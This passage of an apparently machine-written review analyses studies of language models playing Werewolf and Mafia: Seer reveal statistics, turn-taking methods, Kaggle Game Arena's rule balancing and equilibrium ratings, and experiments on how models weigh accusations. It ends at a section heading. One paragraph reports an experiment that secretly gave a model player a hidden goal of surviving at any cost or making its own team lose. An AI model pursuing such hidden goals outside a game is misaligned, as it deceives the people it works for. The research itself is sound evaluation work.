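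A bigger problem with this comparison is that one model played all six village-side seats and another played both werewolves. Bailis and colleagues note that both models seemed able to notice the difference in style and so identify the other team. A villager who sees that two players write unlike everyone else can find the werewolves without judging any claims. That clue would be worthless in a game with mixed teams or among people. GPT-4's wordiness may have hurt it because wordiness is suspicious or only because it differed from the other model's style, and the final does not show which.

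The team describes the game as balanced because, when a model played both sides, the village won 40% to 60% of games for every model but GPT-3.5. Each model played only five of these games, so that range means two or three village wins, which is weak evidence of balance. When Fauchard and colleagues ran four newer models on the same code, the village won 70.75% of games on average. They discarded games in which the Seer or Doctor died first, which favours the village. If those were a third of all games and the village won 40% of them, its overall rate would be about 60%, the top of the range in the team's 2024 results.

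Agarwal and colleagues got the opposite result with the same line-up and their modified bidding. Their werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the village side won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The study's details need some caution because the number of statements is 7,320 in its summary but only 324 in its table of results. The game's fairness evidently depends on the models and on small choices in the program, as well as on the number of werewolves.

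### How the Seers fared

To explain the win rates, Bailis and colleagues looked at how each model played the Seer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro search the game logs for every time a Seer revealed her own role or another player's. Round numbers start at 0, so a first reveal in round 0 happened on the first day.

| Seer played by | Reveals per game | Average round of first reveal | Reveals that exposed a werewolf | Believed | Backfired |
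|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.67 | 61.1% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 1.25 | 0.11 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.33 | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.43 | 1.33 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

"Believed" is the share of exposed werewolves whom the village then exiled. "Backfired" means that the village exiled the Seer instead.

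Bailis and colleagues write that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were believed most often, and conclude that Seers who wait are more convincing. But in their table, Gemini Pro is second with 75.0%, behind GPT-4o with 90.9% and ahead of GPT-4 with 66.7%. This also conflicts with their conclusion about waiting, because Gemini Pro's Seers usually spoke on the first day.

None of these rankings is reliable, because the percentages come from very small counts. Gemini Pro's figures fit 15 reveals, of which four exposed a werewolf and three of those led to an exile. Gemini Flash's 0% is consistent with a single exposed werewolf. GPT-4o's figure fits 10 out of 11 and GPT-3.5's fits one out of five. Luck is unlikely to explain that gap, but the rest of the village side was always the same model as the Seer, so GPT-3.5's low score may reflect villagers who couldn't recognise a true claim. Later studies test belief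 in role claims more directly.

The last column is also hard to interpret. The team defines it as a share of the exposed werewolves, but the numbers fit a share of all reveals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 5.6% is one in 18, but it exposed only 11 werewolves. GPT-3.5's 23.1% is three in 13. If all three cases followed a true accusation, as the definition implies, three of its five accusations got the Seer exiled.

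GPT-4's tendency to wait also had a drawback, because its Seers first spoke on the third day on average. In an eight-player game with no successful exile and no save, that is the last day before the werewolves equal the villagers in number, so the village has little time to use what the Seer reports.

### Deciding when to speak

Bidding made the decision to speak a part of the agent's play, and researchers have since tried other ways of handling it.

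One is to charge agents for speaking. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) describes an auction for teams of agents with a shared goal and a limited budget for messages. Each winner pays for the value the others lose because its message takes up room. Suppose there is room for one message, and three agents value theirs at 5, 3 and 2. The first agent speaks and pays 3, the value of the second agent's unheard message. If the third agent bid 6 to get in, it would pay 5 for a message worth 2, so it would lose by exaggerating. Such an auction is meant to pick the messages with the most value for the team. Werewolf players have no such common aim, since a werewolf's best message is valuable to him because it misleads everyone else.

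Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, got rid of turns. Their agent, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, joined people in a group chat where anyone could post at any moment. The model decides whether to send a message or wait before it writes anything. With n players left, the prompt urges it to speak up if it has sent less than 1/n of the messages and to listen more if it has sent more. The program delays each message by one second per word to imitate typing.

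Over 21 games of Mafia with 64 human participants, the agent sent 4.28 messages per day phase and the humans 4.54. The prompt steers the agent toward an average share of the messages, which makes this match less impressive. The gaps between messages also resembled the human ones. The content of the agent's messages more likely gave it away. It wrote about 11 words per message, compared with four for the humans, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

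In the same games, the most talkative player of the day was the one most likely to be voted out. This fits what happened to GPT-4's werewolves, but it does not prove that talking causes exile. Players under suspicion have to defend themselves, so they may talk more because they were accused. How much a player speaks is also a poor guide to its intentions. Fauchard and colleagues secretly gave one player a different goal, either to survive at any cost or to make its own team lose, and found no change in how often it spoke that held across models and roles.

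Language models seem better at following a conversation than at joining it. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, found that models reading only the text of recorded meetings predicted the next speaker better than human judges did. *When2Speak* (2026) reports on four models trained to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak. They spoke at only 21% to 26% of the points where they should have, but almost never where they shouldn't have. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the smallest, with 4 billion.

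Bidding and scheduling both happen before the player writes a message, so it commits to speaking without a particular message to judge. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues reversed this order in *Beyond What to Say* (October 2026), where the agent drafts a message before deciding whether to speak. They entered the agent in a new track of the AIWolf contest's natural-language division. Each player there may speak whenever it likes during a ten-minute day, but at most four times, so a wasted message uses up one of its few chances.

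Their agent thinks in private whenever someone speaks or ten seconds pass in silence. It produces one quick reaction and three more deliberate ideas, and a language model scores each from 1 to 5 for how much it is worth saying now. The criteria include relevance, usefulness to the agent's team and the risk of giving away a secret. What happens next depends on whose turn it seems to be:

- If someone has just addressed the agent, it always answers, with its highest-rated idea.
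- If the floor is open, it speaks when its best deliberate idea scores at least 4.0.
- If another player is expected to answer, it interrupts only for a score of at least 4.3.

When no deliberate idea is good enough, the agent sometimes voices the quick reaction, so that it doesn't fall silent for too long.

The method comes from *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), which reports clear gains over earlier methods in ordinary, cooperative conversation, including better-judged turn-taking. Tanaka's team could not show the same for Werewolf. Ten people watched replays of 60 five-player games in which copies of one agent filled every seat. Half the games used the new method. In the other half, the agent followed the same turn-taking rules but did not score its thoughts, and spoke with probability 0.3 when anyone could speak. The new agent averaged higher on all six rating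 scales, including 3.9 against 3.3 out of 7 for the timing of speech and silence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people thought the simpler agent seemed more natural, three chose the new one and three had no preference.

The most common complaint about the new agent was that its players ignored direct questions. It makes five calls to a language model before each message, compared with two for the simpler agent, so its answers can arrive late. In one printed game, three players are left, and a werewolf named George has to defend himself against an accusation from a now-dead player who had claimed to be the Seer. After a silence, he decides to ask a villager named Mio why she believed that player, an idea that scored 4.4. But 0.2 seconds before his message appears, the third player asks him for his own reasons and his vote. George had not read the question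 yet, but he seems to be dodging it, and players looking for evasion may take that as a sign of guilt.

The ratings don't show how much timing matters, because the new method also changes what the agents say. Several viewers preferred its arguments, which may have raised the scores. Tanaka and colleagues suggest keeping the content of a dialogue fixed and varying only the timing of the players' speech. Li and colleagues' method of replaying saved games would suit such an experiment.

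## Kaggle Game Arena: 31,472 games and a rating by role

In Werewolf Arena, Bailis and colleagues played 10 games per pairing and used a single model for each team. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs a much larger contest in which different models share a team. The developers' September 2026 technical report, *Game Arena*, covers 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models.

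### The rules and the prompts

The game uses the usual eight-player line-up. At night the Doctor acts first. He may not protect himself, and he may not protect the same player two nights in a row. The Seer then checks a player. The werewolves vote on a victim one after the other, and the second knows what the first chose. If they disagree, nobody dies.

In the morning a moderator announces who died and that player's role. The survivors speak in a fixed order for at most two full cycles, so they don't bid for turns. They then vote one at a time, and the player with the most votes is exiled and has their role revealed. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled. The first speaker and the first voter change every day.

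Revealing roles gives the village information it doesn't get in Werewolf Arena. If a self-declared Seer calls a player a werewolf and that player turns out to be a villager, everyone knows the Seer was lying. Exiling someone is also easier here, because the leading candidate doesn't need more than half the votes.

Before each decision, the program gives the model a prompt in four parts: the rules and its own role, the current state of the game, a log of everything it has observed and thought so far, and an instruction, such as to vote or write a message. The prompt tells the model to aim for its team's victory rather than its own survival, since a villager may have to sacrifice himself to expose a werewolf. The model replies with private reasoning and a public action in separate fields, and the other players see only the action. This makes a werewolf less likely to blurt out its role, as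 Zelai Xu's werewolves sometimes did.

If the log becomes too long for a model, the program keeps the most recent 75% and tries again, so a model might not see the earliest claims in a long game. A model that repeatedly returns unreadable output forfeits its turn. All eight models ran with their providers' default settings and had no extra training or tools.

### Balancing the two sides

In pilot games under more permissive rules, the village won too easily. The Seer announced herself on the first day, and the Doctor protected her every night after that. The werewolves could stop her reports only by killing the Doctor, whose identity they didn't know. If the first night's victim was an ordinary villager and the first exile was not the Doctor, the werewolves have three or four targets besides the Seer on the second night, so their chance of killing the Doctor is 1/3 or 1/4. Every night they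 miss, the Seer checks another player.

To measure the effect of the rules, the team had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets.

| | Standard | No self-protection | Fixed order | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking and voting order | Random first player | Random first player | Fixed | Rotates |
| Tied vote | Random choice | Random choice | Nobody leaves | Nobody leaves |
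| Doctor may protect himself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Village side's win rate | 73.4% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

The standard rules gave the village side far more than the 47% that Wang's simulation gives an honest Seer without a Doctor. The balanced rules, which became the official ones, differ from them in four ways:

- The Doctor can't protect himself.
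- The Doctor can't protect the same player on consecutive nights.
- A tied vote, by day or by night, removes nobody.
- The first speaker and first voter rotate.

The ban on consecutive protection targets the partnership between Seer and Doctor. A Doctor who protects the Seer on the second night has to leave her exposed on the third, when the werewolves can kill her before she reports her latest check. But there is little evidence that the ban accounted for most of the improvement in balance. The largest fall, from 72.4% to 60.6%, came when the team fixed the speaking and voting order and stopped breaking ties at random, while the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. That drop is about four times its standard error. The last step, which added the ban and rotated the order, brought a further fall of only 3.9 points, which could be chance. The rotation may have helped the village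 and hidden some of the ban's effect, and the experiment can't separate the two.

With 500 games, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so the final figure of 56.7% still favours the village side. That figure comes from one model playing against itself. The balance could well be different for weaker models, or for a mix of models that reason differently.

### From win rates to a rating

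A plain average over games gives skill as an ordinary villager four times as much weight as skill as the Seer, because the game has four villagers and one Seer. Playing more games wouldn't change that. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) showed in *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to this sort of repetition in the data. They proposed treating evaluation as a three-player game, and Game Arena uses their method.

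The calculation starts with v(model, role), the fraction of its games in a role that a model won. Eight models and four roles give 32 win rates. If the models played the Seer equally often, each would have done so in about 3,900 games, and the standard error of its win rate as Seer would be only about 0.8 percentage points.

Next comes an imaginary game, which a program solves and nobody actually plays. Competitor A chooses a model, competitor B chooses a model, and a selector chooses a role. If they choose models a and b and role r, the payoffs are:

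- Competitor A receives v(a, r) − v(b, r).
- Competitor B receives v(b, r) − v(a, r).
- The selector receives the size of the difference, |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|.

The competitors gain by picking the model that does better in the chosen role. The selector gains by choosing a role in which the two models differ a lot, and gains nothing from a role that all models play equally well.

The solution is a correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical referee draws a combination of two models and a role, using probabilities that all three players know, and privately tells each player which choice to make. The probabilities are in equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Many sets of probabilities usually meet this condition, so the team uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows. The team avoided the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in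 which the players choose independently, because it might select only one role and make the ranking depend on luck in that role's games.

A model's equilibrium rating is its average payoff against the opponent and role that the referee draws.

### Two models and two roles

Suppose there are only two models, X and Y, with these invented win rates:

| | As werewolf | As Seer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% |
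| Y | 40% | 58% |

X is better in both roles, so a competitor told to choose Y would always do better by switching to X. In equilibrium, both competitors therefore choose X. The difference between them is then zero in either role, so the selector has no reason to prefer one, and maximum entropy gives each role a probability of ½. X meets only itself, so its rating is 0. Y would lose to X by 10 points as a werewolf and by 2 as the Seer, so its rating is ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−2) = −6.

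If the two Seer figures are swapped, Y leads 60% to 58% in that role. Neither model is then best in every role, and both appear in the equilibrium. The selector will accept the Seer role only when both competitors have the same model, because if their models differed, switching to werewolf would raise its payoff from 2 to 10. Every comparison between X and Y therefore takes place in the werewolf role, where the gap between them is larger. The most even set of probabilities that meets all these conditions gives X a rating of 0 and Y a rating of about −2.5.

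The leader scores zero in both cases, which is the best possible rating. The two competitors have opposite payoffs and neither has an advantage, so each averages zero. If a model had a rating above zero, a competitor could gain by always choosing it, and the probabilities would not be an equilibrium. The other ratings measure how far each model falls below zero.

For the same reason, ratings from different dates are not comparable. When a stronger model enters, its rating is near zero and the former leader's rating falls below that, even if the former leader plays as before.

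### Allowing for luck

To allow for luck, the team treats each win rate as uncertain before solving the imaginary game, and converts the comparison between two models into the probability that one would come out ahead of the other. More uncertainty moves this probability towards one half, which is meant to give noisy roles less influence.

The formula in *Game Arena* probably doesn't achieve this. It sets the standard deviation at √(v(1 − v)), which is the spread of a single game's result and does not shrink as the number of games grows. With win rates of 60% and 50%, the better model then comes out ahead with probability 0.56, however many games are played. The standard deviation also varies only from 0.46 to 0.50 for win rates between 30% and 70%, so no role would look much noisier than another. The program may use a different formula from the published one.

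A bootstrap produces the margins of error. The program draws 31,472 games at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, so some games appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates every win rate and solves the imaginary game again to get new ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings gives its interval. The interval accounts for luck in the games but not for the effect of a different prompt, rule set or group of opponents.

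### The eight ratings

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
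| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Gemini 3 Pro's rating is slightly above the theoretical maximum of zero, presumably because of an approximation in the calculation, and its interval includes zero. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is small, but their intervals narrowly miss overlapping. The intervals for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap, so their order is uncertain. The two Grok models have nearly equal ratings.

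The team argues that the equilibrium rating separates the models better than traditional ratings do, based on a comparison with OpenSkill and a form of Elo designed for groups. The Elo ratings in the table, which come from comparing models two at a time, do better than those two and separate as many neighbouring models as the equilibrium rating. Each column has three pairs of neighbours whose intervals don't overlap. The equilibrium rating separates Opus from Sonnet, which Elo doesn't quite do, while only Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. The equilibrium rating's main advantage is therefore that it can be divided by role.

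Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast do worse when they play the Seer. The team suggests that they have trouble sharing what they know without attracting suspicion. That is plausible, but a Seer can also do badly by checking the wrong players, revealing too late or dying early, and win rates can't separate these causes. GPT-5 mini does badly in every role. The team says both Gemini models contribute positively in all roles, which doesn't quite fit Flash's total of −0.36%, so the breakdown by role may use a different baseline from the table.

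Some cheaper models have higher ratings than more expensive ones. Of the eight models, only Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro are not beaten by any other model on both rating and cost per game. Moving from Grok 4.1 Fast to Gemini 3 Flash costs little and brings most of the possible improvement in rating.

### A Google contest with Google models in the lead

Google DeepMind, Kaggle and Google Cloud built Game Arena, and Google's models came first and second. Kelly (2026) announced that result in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* in February, when Google added Werewolf to the public site. Kelly calls the platform independent but is a product manager at Google DeepMind. The team balanced the rules with Gemini 3 Pro in every seat, so the official rules suit a table of players who play like Gemini, though this gives Gemini no obvious advantage.

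Outsiders can check much of the work because the team has published the code, the prompts and the complete game records. Other researchers have since used the records to study when players believe a claim. Google's models also don't win everything on the platform. In the poker results from the September report, GPT-5.2 comes first and Gemini 3 Pro eighth out of ten, although The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put Google's models at the top of all the platform's rankings in early 2026.

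The Werewolf leader also changed. On April 2, 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had entered Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard in first place with a rating of 0.078%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38% (Doroshenko, 2026). The newsletter gives no intervals, so the size of the lead is uncertain. GPT-5.4's rating is slightly lower than the 0.10% in the table for Gemini 3 Pro, but both are leaders' ratings near zero and do not show which model would win. The September analysis covers models from February, so it leaves out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

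### What an Elo gap of 151 means

The Elo ratings are easier to turn into results. The team compared two models whenever one won a game that the other lost, whatever roles they had. If the difference between their ratings is D, the stronger model's expected share of those comparisons is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini, D is 151, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.42) = 0.70. In games where one of the two wins and the other loses, Gemini 3 Pro should win about 70% of the time.

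The same two models are 800 points apart on Game Arena's main chess leaderboard, so the stronger one has an expected score of 99% against the other. A Werewolf player has much less control over the result because seven other players affect it. A weak model can win with good teammates, and a strong one can lose because the villagers exiled their own Seer.

The difference between first and last is also larger than it looks from the equilibrium ratings. Of the 28 pairs of seats, 12 consist of a werewolf and a village-side player. If each model played once in every game, any two models would be on opposite sides in 43% of games. If Gemini 3 Pro won 70% of those games against GPT-5 mini and shared the result of all the others, its overall win rate would be about 17 points higher. Their equilibrium ratings differ by only 6.9 points, so differences in these ratings shouldn't be read as ordinary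 differences in win rate.

### How many games a ranking needs

The last column below uses the same formula to show how many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart. It gives the number at which the expected lead equals the 95% margin of error, treating each comparison as an independent coin toss. With that many comparisons, the lead would be distinguishable from chance only about half the time.

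| Models | Elo gap | Expected score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini | 151 | 70% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 54% | 640 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 52% | 3,200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 | 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |

A thousand games would give about 430 comparisons for each pair of models if every model had one seat per game. That is enough to distinguish the best model from the worst, but not to separate most models ranked next to each other. No practical number of games would show whether Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 ranks higher. Over 10 games against another model, a model with an expected score of 70% would win five or fewer about 15% of the time.

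The team also measured the problem by counting cycles. A cycle occurs when model A beats B more often than it loses to B, B does the same against C, and C does the same against A, so the three models have no consistent order. The full record contains no cycles. Random samples of 31,472 games from it averaged 0.047 cycles, so nearly all of them gave a consistent order. Samples of 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles.

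In a small Werewolf tournament, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A may well be due to luck, though cycles are often taken as a sign that models have different strengths. A ranking without cycles can still have adjacent models in the wrong order, so the absence of cycles doesn't prove that enough games have been played.

The team also ranked the models by two voting methods, and both gave the same order as the equilibrium rating. Copeland's method counts how many opponents each model beats overall, and Ranked Pairs builds an order from the head-to-head results. The three rankings aren't independent, however, because they all use the same games, and the two voting methods always agree when there are no cycles or ties. In the bootstrap samples, Gemini 3 Pro was always first under Ranked Pairs within the 95% interval, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked second or third and GPT-5.2 ranked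 second to fourth.

### Measuring teammates

Because models share teams, the records can also show whether some are better teammates than others. The researchers first ranked pairs of models. One pair beats another when both of its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose.

The results for the 28 pairs were too close to rank, more likely because many pairs are about equally strong than because data is missing. The team partly blames missing data, since 368 of the 756 comparisons between pairs never occurred. But 336 of those could not have occurred, because the two pairs have a model in common and that model can't both win and lose. Only 32 of the remaining 420 comparisons are missing.

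The team then tried a substitution index, which measures what happens to a group's win rate when one model replaces another. A group consists of the models that hold the same role in a game, such as its four ordinary villagers or its two werewolves. Let V(C) be the share of games that group C wins. For models a and b, the index is the average, over all groups containing a, of

V(C) − V(C with b in place of a)

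If werewolf teams of models P and Q win 45% of their games and teams of R and Q win 50%, replacing P with R improves the team, but the formula gives 45 − 50 = −5 points. The researchers say that a positive value means the replacement helps, so either the formula or their explanation has the wrong sign. The error probably doesn't affect their conclusions, because those follow the order of the overall ratings.

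Gemini 3 Pro improves the group in every role, whichever model it replaces. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 also help, except when they replace Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini generally make the group worse, and the results for the two Claude models depend on the role and the model they replace.

For the Seer and Doctor, the index doesn't measure teamwork. Each of those groups has only one member, so the index subtracts one model's win rate in the role from another's. Werewolf teams are a better test, because eight models can form only 36 teams of two, including teams where both players use the same model, for an average of about 870 games per team. The four ordinary villagers can be any of 330 combinations of models, with an average of only 95 games each. The researchers report no intervals for the index.

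The index also can't separate cooperation from individual skill. A model that always identifies the werewolf raises its team's win rate even if it ignores everyone else. Showing that two models work especially well together would require their team to win more often than their results with other partners predict.

### Scores for survival, identification and voting

Counting wins takes thousands of games and doesn't reveal what a model did well. Some researchers therefore score intermediate achievements. The Game Arena team tried several of these scores and decided against using them to rank models:

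- The survival rate of key roles was close to 0.5 for most models. It penalises a player who dies usefully, such as a werewolf who sacrifices himself to protect his partner.
- Identification precision, the share of a player's guesses about others that are right, was around 0.65 for all the models.
- The voting success score was close to 1 for all of them. The players usually agree on a target during the discussion, so the final vote mainly shows that they went along with the group. A player may also vote against his own judgement to avoid giving himself away.
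- The margin and speed of victory hardly varied either.

These are good reasons not to rank models by such scores. But a measure isn't necessarily bad because every model scores the same on it. The eight models may be about equally good at identifying werewolves and differ in whether other players believe them. A score can also help diagnose a change in one model, as when Ye and colleagues found that their trained Witch poisoned werewolves more often.

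*WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its evaluation on scores of this kind. It adapts three from DSGBench, an earlier collection of strategy games for testing language models, and adds one for each special role. The Seer's score, for example, is the share of the werewolves that she checks. A werewolf's score combines the share of rounds he survives with a bonus for being alive at the end, so a werewolf who sacrifices himself and wins the game for his team scores badly.

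Three models played a 12-player game with four werewolves, a Seer, a Witch, a Hunter, a Guard and four ordinary villagers. One model played each side, and each configuration had 10 games.

| Model | Opponent | Identification precision | Voting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Doubao | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Doubao | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Doubao | GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.91 |
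| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Doubao | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The scores vary a great deal, unlike those in Game Arena. One likely reason is that a single model controlled each side, so its mistakes were not averaged with those of other models. Chance also has more influence when there are only 10 games. The scores depend heavily on the opponent too. For example, Doubao's identification precision nearly doubles when it plays GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3. Doubao has the two highest figures in the table, although Xia and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 is the best of the three models in nearly every respect.

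In an eight-player version, the players elect a sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half. After a first vote, the sheriff recommends someone to exile and the players vote again. The sheriff's score is the share of votes that change to the recommended player. This measures persuasion more directly than survival does, but a sheriff who has already persuaded everyone before the first vote scores zero because nobody changes their vote. No sheriff scored above 0.06 in the basic version of the game, which could mean that they had little influence or that the others already agreed with them.

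Having many scores also makes it easy to find an improvement somewhere. Xia and colleagues gave Doubao a store of past votes, adapted from the experience pool of Yuzhuang Xu's team, and reported that its overall performance improved. But of the 14 scores in their table, seven against each of two opponents, six rose, six fell and two stayed the same.

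## When role claims and accusations are believed

A Seer's check helps the village only if other players believe it, and win rates don't show whether they did. Werewolf Arena's table of Seers covered too few claims to show how often players believe them, but later studies measure belief directly. Their results are easier to judge if we know what a careful listener would conclude.

### Two Seers and one listener

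In the invented seven-player game, Players 3 and 5 each claim to be the Seer and to have found that the other is a werewolf. Player 1, an ordinary villager, must decide which of them to believe. The assumptions are that Player 3 speaks first, village-side players never pose as the Seer, and werewolves don't accuse each other.

Player 1 then has to compare three possibilities:

- **A:** Player 3 is the Seer and Player 5 is a werewolf.
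- **B:** Player 3 is a werewolf and Player 5 is the Seer.
- **C:** Player 3 is a werewolf and Player 5 is the Doctor or an ordinary villager.

Before anyone speaks, these three possibilities have weights of 1, 1 and 3, based on the number of ways to deal the roles. Player 1 then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of hearing what he just heard if that possibility were true.

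A real Seer checks one of six players on the first night, so under A the chance of this exact report is 1/6. Suppose a werewolf opens the day with a false claim one time in six and picks his target at random from the four survivors who aren't his partner. Under B and C the chance is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. The weights for A, B and C become 4, 1 and 3, so Player 3's claim has a 50% chance of being true.

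The counter-claim eliminates C, because a Doctor or an ordinary villager wouldn't have made it. Suppose an accused werewolf gives this answer one time in three. Under B, the real Seer would certainly object, but he would have checked his accuser only one time in six. The weights are now 4 × 1/3 for A and 1 × 1/6 for B, or 8 to 1.

| Player 1 has heard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 60% |
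| The claim | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| The counter-claim | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Player 5's answer therefore counts against him. The exact figures depend on invented habits, but Player 3 would stay ahead, at 57%, even if every werewolf opened the day with a false claim.

Suppose the vote is tied, nobody leaves, and both claimants survive the night. In the morning Player 5 says that he has checked Player 1 and found him innocent. Player 1 knows he is innocent, but the claim is poor evidence that Player 5 is the Seer. A real Seer would have had four players left to check, so the chance of his picking Player 1 was 1/4. A werewolf knows who the other werewolves are, so he can call Player 1 innocent whenever he likes without being wrong. If a werewolf would also do this a quarter of the time, the odds against Player 5 stay at 8 to 1, and if he would do it more often, they increase.

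A confirmed report of guilt is much stronger evidence. Suppose Player 3 says she checked Player 2 and found a werewolf, the village exiles Player 2, and the moderator confirms it. A real Seer would have checked Player 2 one time in four. A lying werewolf would have had to accuse his own partner, which he might do one time in twenty. The confirmed report therefore multiplies the odds by five, to 40 to 1, or a 98% chance that she is the Seer.

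### How accusations change beliefs

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how models react to a single charge. Seven open-weight models played 200 games with the same seven roles as in the example. Claude Opus 4.6 then found 1,224 messages in which one player cast doubt on another. It labelled each message a suspicion if the speaker sounded unsure, or an accusation if the speaker stated outright that the target was a werewolf. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of the messages, and their agreed labels matched Claude's on 144.

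The team next had 29 open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters read the games from the viewpoint of a surviving village-side player. Some ran both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 40 configurations. Six of the seven models that had played the games were also among the 29, so some readers judged speeches by copies of themselves.

The model first rates the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village side) to +3 (strongly werewolf). The program then shows the model the message and these ratings, and prompts it to report how far the message has moved its belief about each player, again from −3 to +3. If a model playing as Player 1 rates Player 5 at 0 and reports a shift of +2 after Player 3's claim, the study records +2.

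The shift is therefore the model's own estimate, not the difference between two independent ratings. Showing the model its earlier ratings focuses it on the new message, but may also make it less likely to change them. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, 42% of reported shifts were zero, so an average shift of one point is substantial.

Averaged over the 40 configurations, an outright accusation from a village-side player moved the target 0.98 points towards werewolf, and a suspicion 0.49. When the speaker was a werewolf, the figures were 0.74 and 0.30. Outright accusations may have a larger effect because they sound more certain or because they come with better evidence, such as a Seer's check, and the study doesn't separate the two. Certainty alone should carry little weight, because a liar can sound as certain as an honest player.

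The listener's earlier opinion of the accuser also made a large difference. The table shows the average shifts for the open-weight configurations with at least 30 billion parameters and for six frontier models from a preliminary experiment. These were two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Listener's view of the accuser | Accuser's true side | Large open models: target | Large open models: accuser | Frontier models: target | Frontier models: accuser |
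|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Village | +0.96 | −0.43 | +0.63 | −0.39 |
| Trusted | Werewolf | +1.00 | −0.43 | +0.81 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | Village | +0.72 | −0.63 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Neutral | Werewolf | +0.60 | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| Distrusted | Village | +0.10 | +0.39 | −0.46 | +1.14 |
| Distrusted | Werewolf | −0.12 | +0.47 | −0.62 | +0.87 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the first two rows as uncritical trust, because a trusted werewolf sways the listener as much as a trusted villager does. But a listener who trusts both has no direct way of knowing which one is lying, so much of the mistake was made earlier, when the listener came to trust a werewolf.

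The models also seem to have given little weight to the accusation itself. Across the 40 configurations, accusations from trusted village-side players shifted the models' view of the target by 0.94 when true and 0.96 when false. This may be because the models already suspected the real werewolves, which left less room for suspicion to rise.

The small models did worse with accusers they distrusted. When a werewolf they distrusted accused another player, models with up to 4 billion parameters still became more suspicious of the target, by 0.30 points, and less suspicious of the werewolf, by 0.56 points. The large open models became slightly less suspicious of the target and slightly more suspicious of the werewolf.

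The neutral rows are the best evidence that frontier models respond to more than the speaker's reputation. In these rows, the models believed villagers to some extent, hardly believed werewolves, and became more suspicious of werewolves who made accusations. Small differences in trust may explain some of this gap, since "neutral" covers ratings from −1 to +1. Werewolves also mostly accuse innocent players, so the models may have recognised that the target was innocent rather than that the speaker was dishonest.

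Frontier models' resistance can hurt honest players. When these models distrusted a village-side accuser, the accusation made them 1.14 points more suspicious of the accuser and 0.46 points less suspicious of the target. A real Seer whom the other players already distrust may therefore make her position worse by reporting a true check.

### A game with one vote to win

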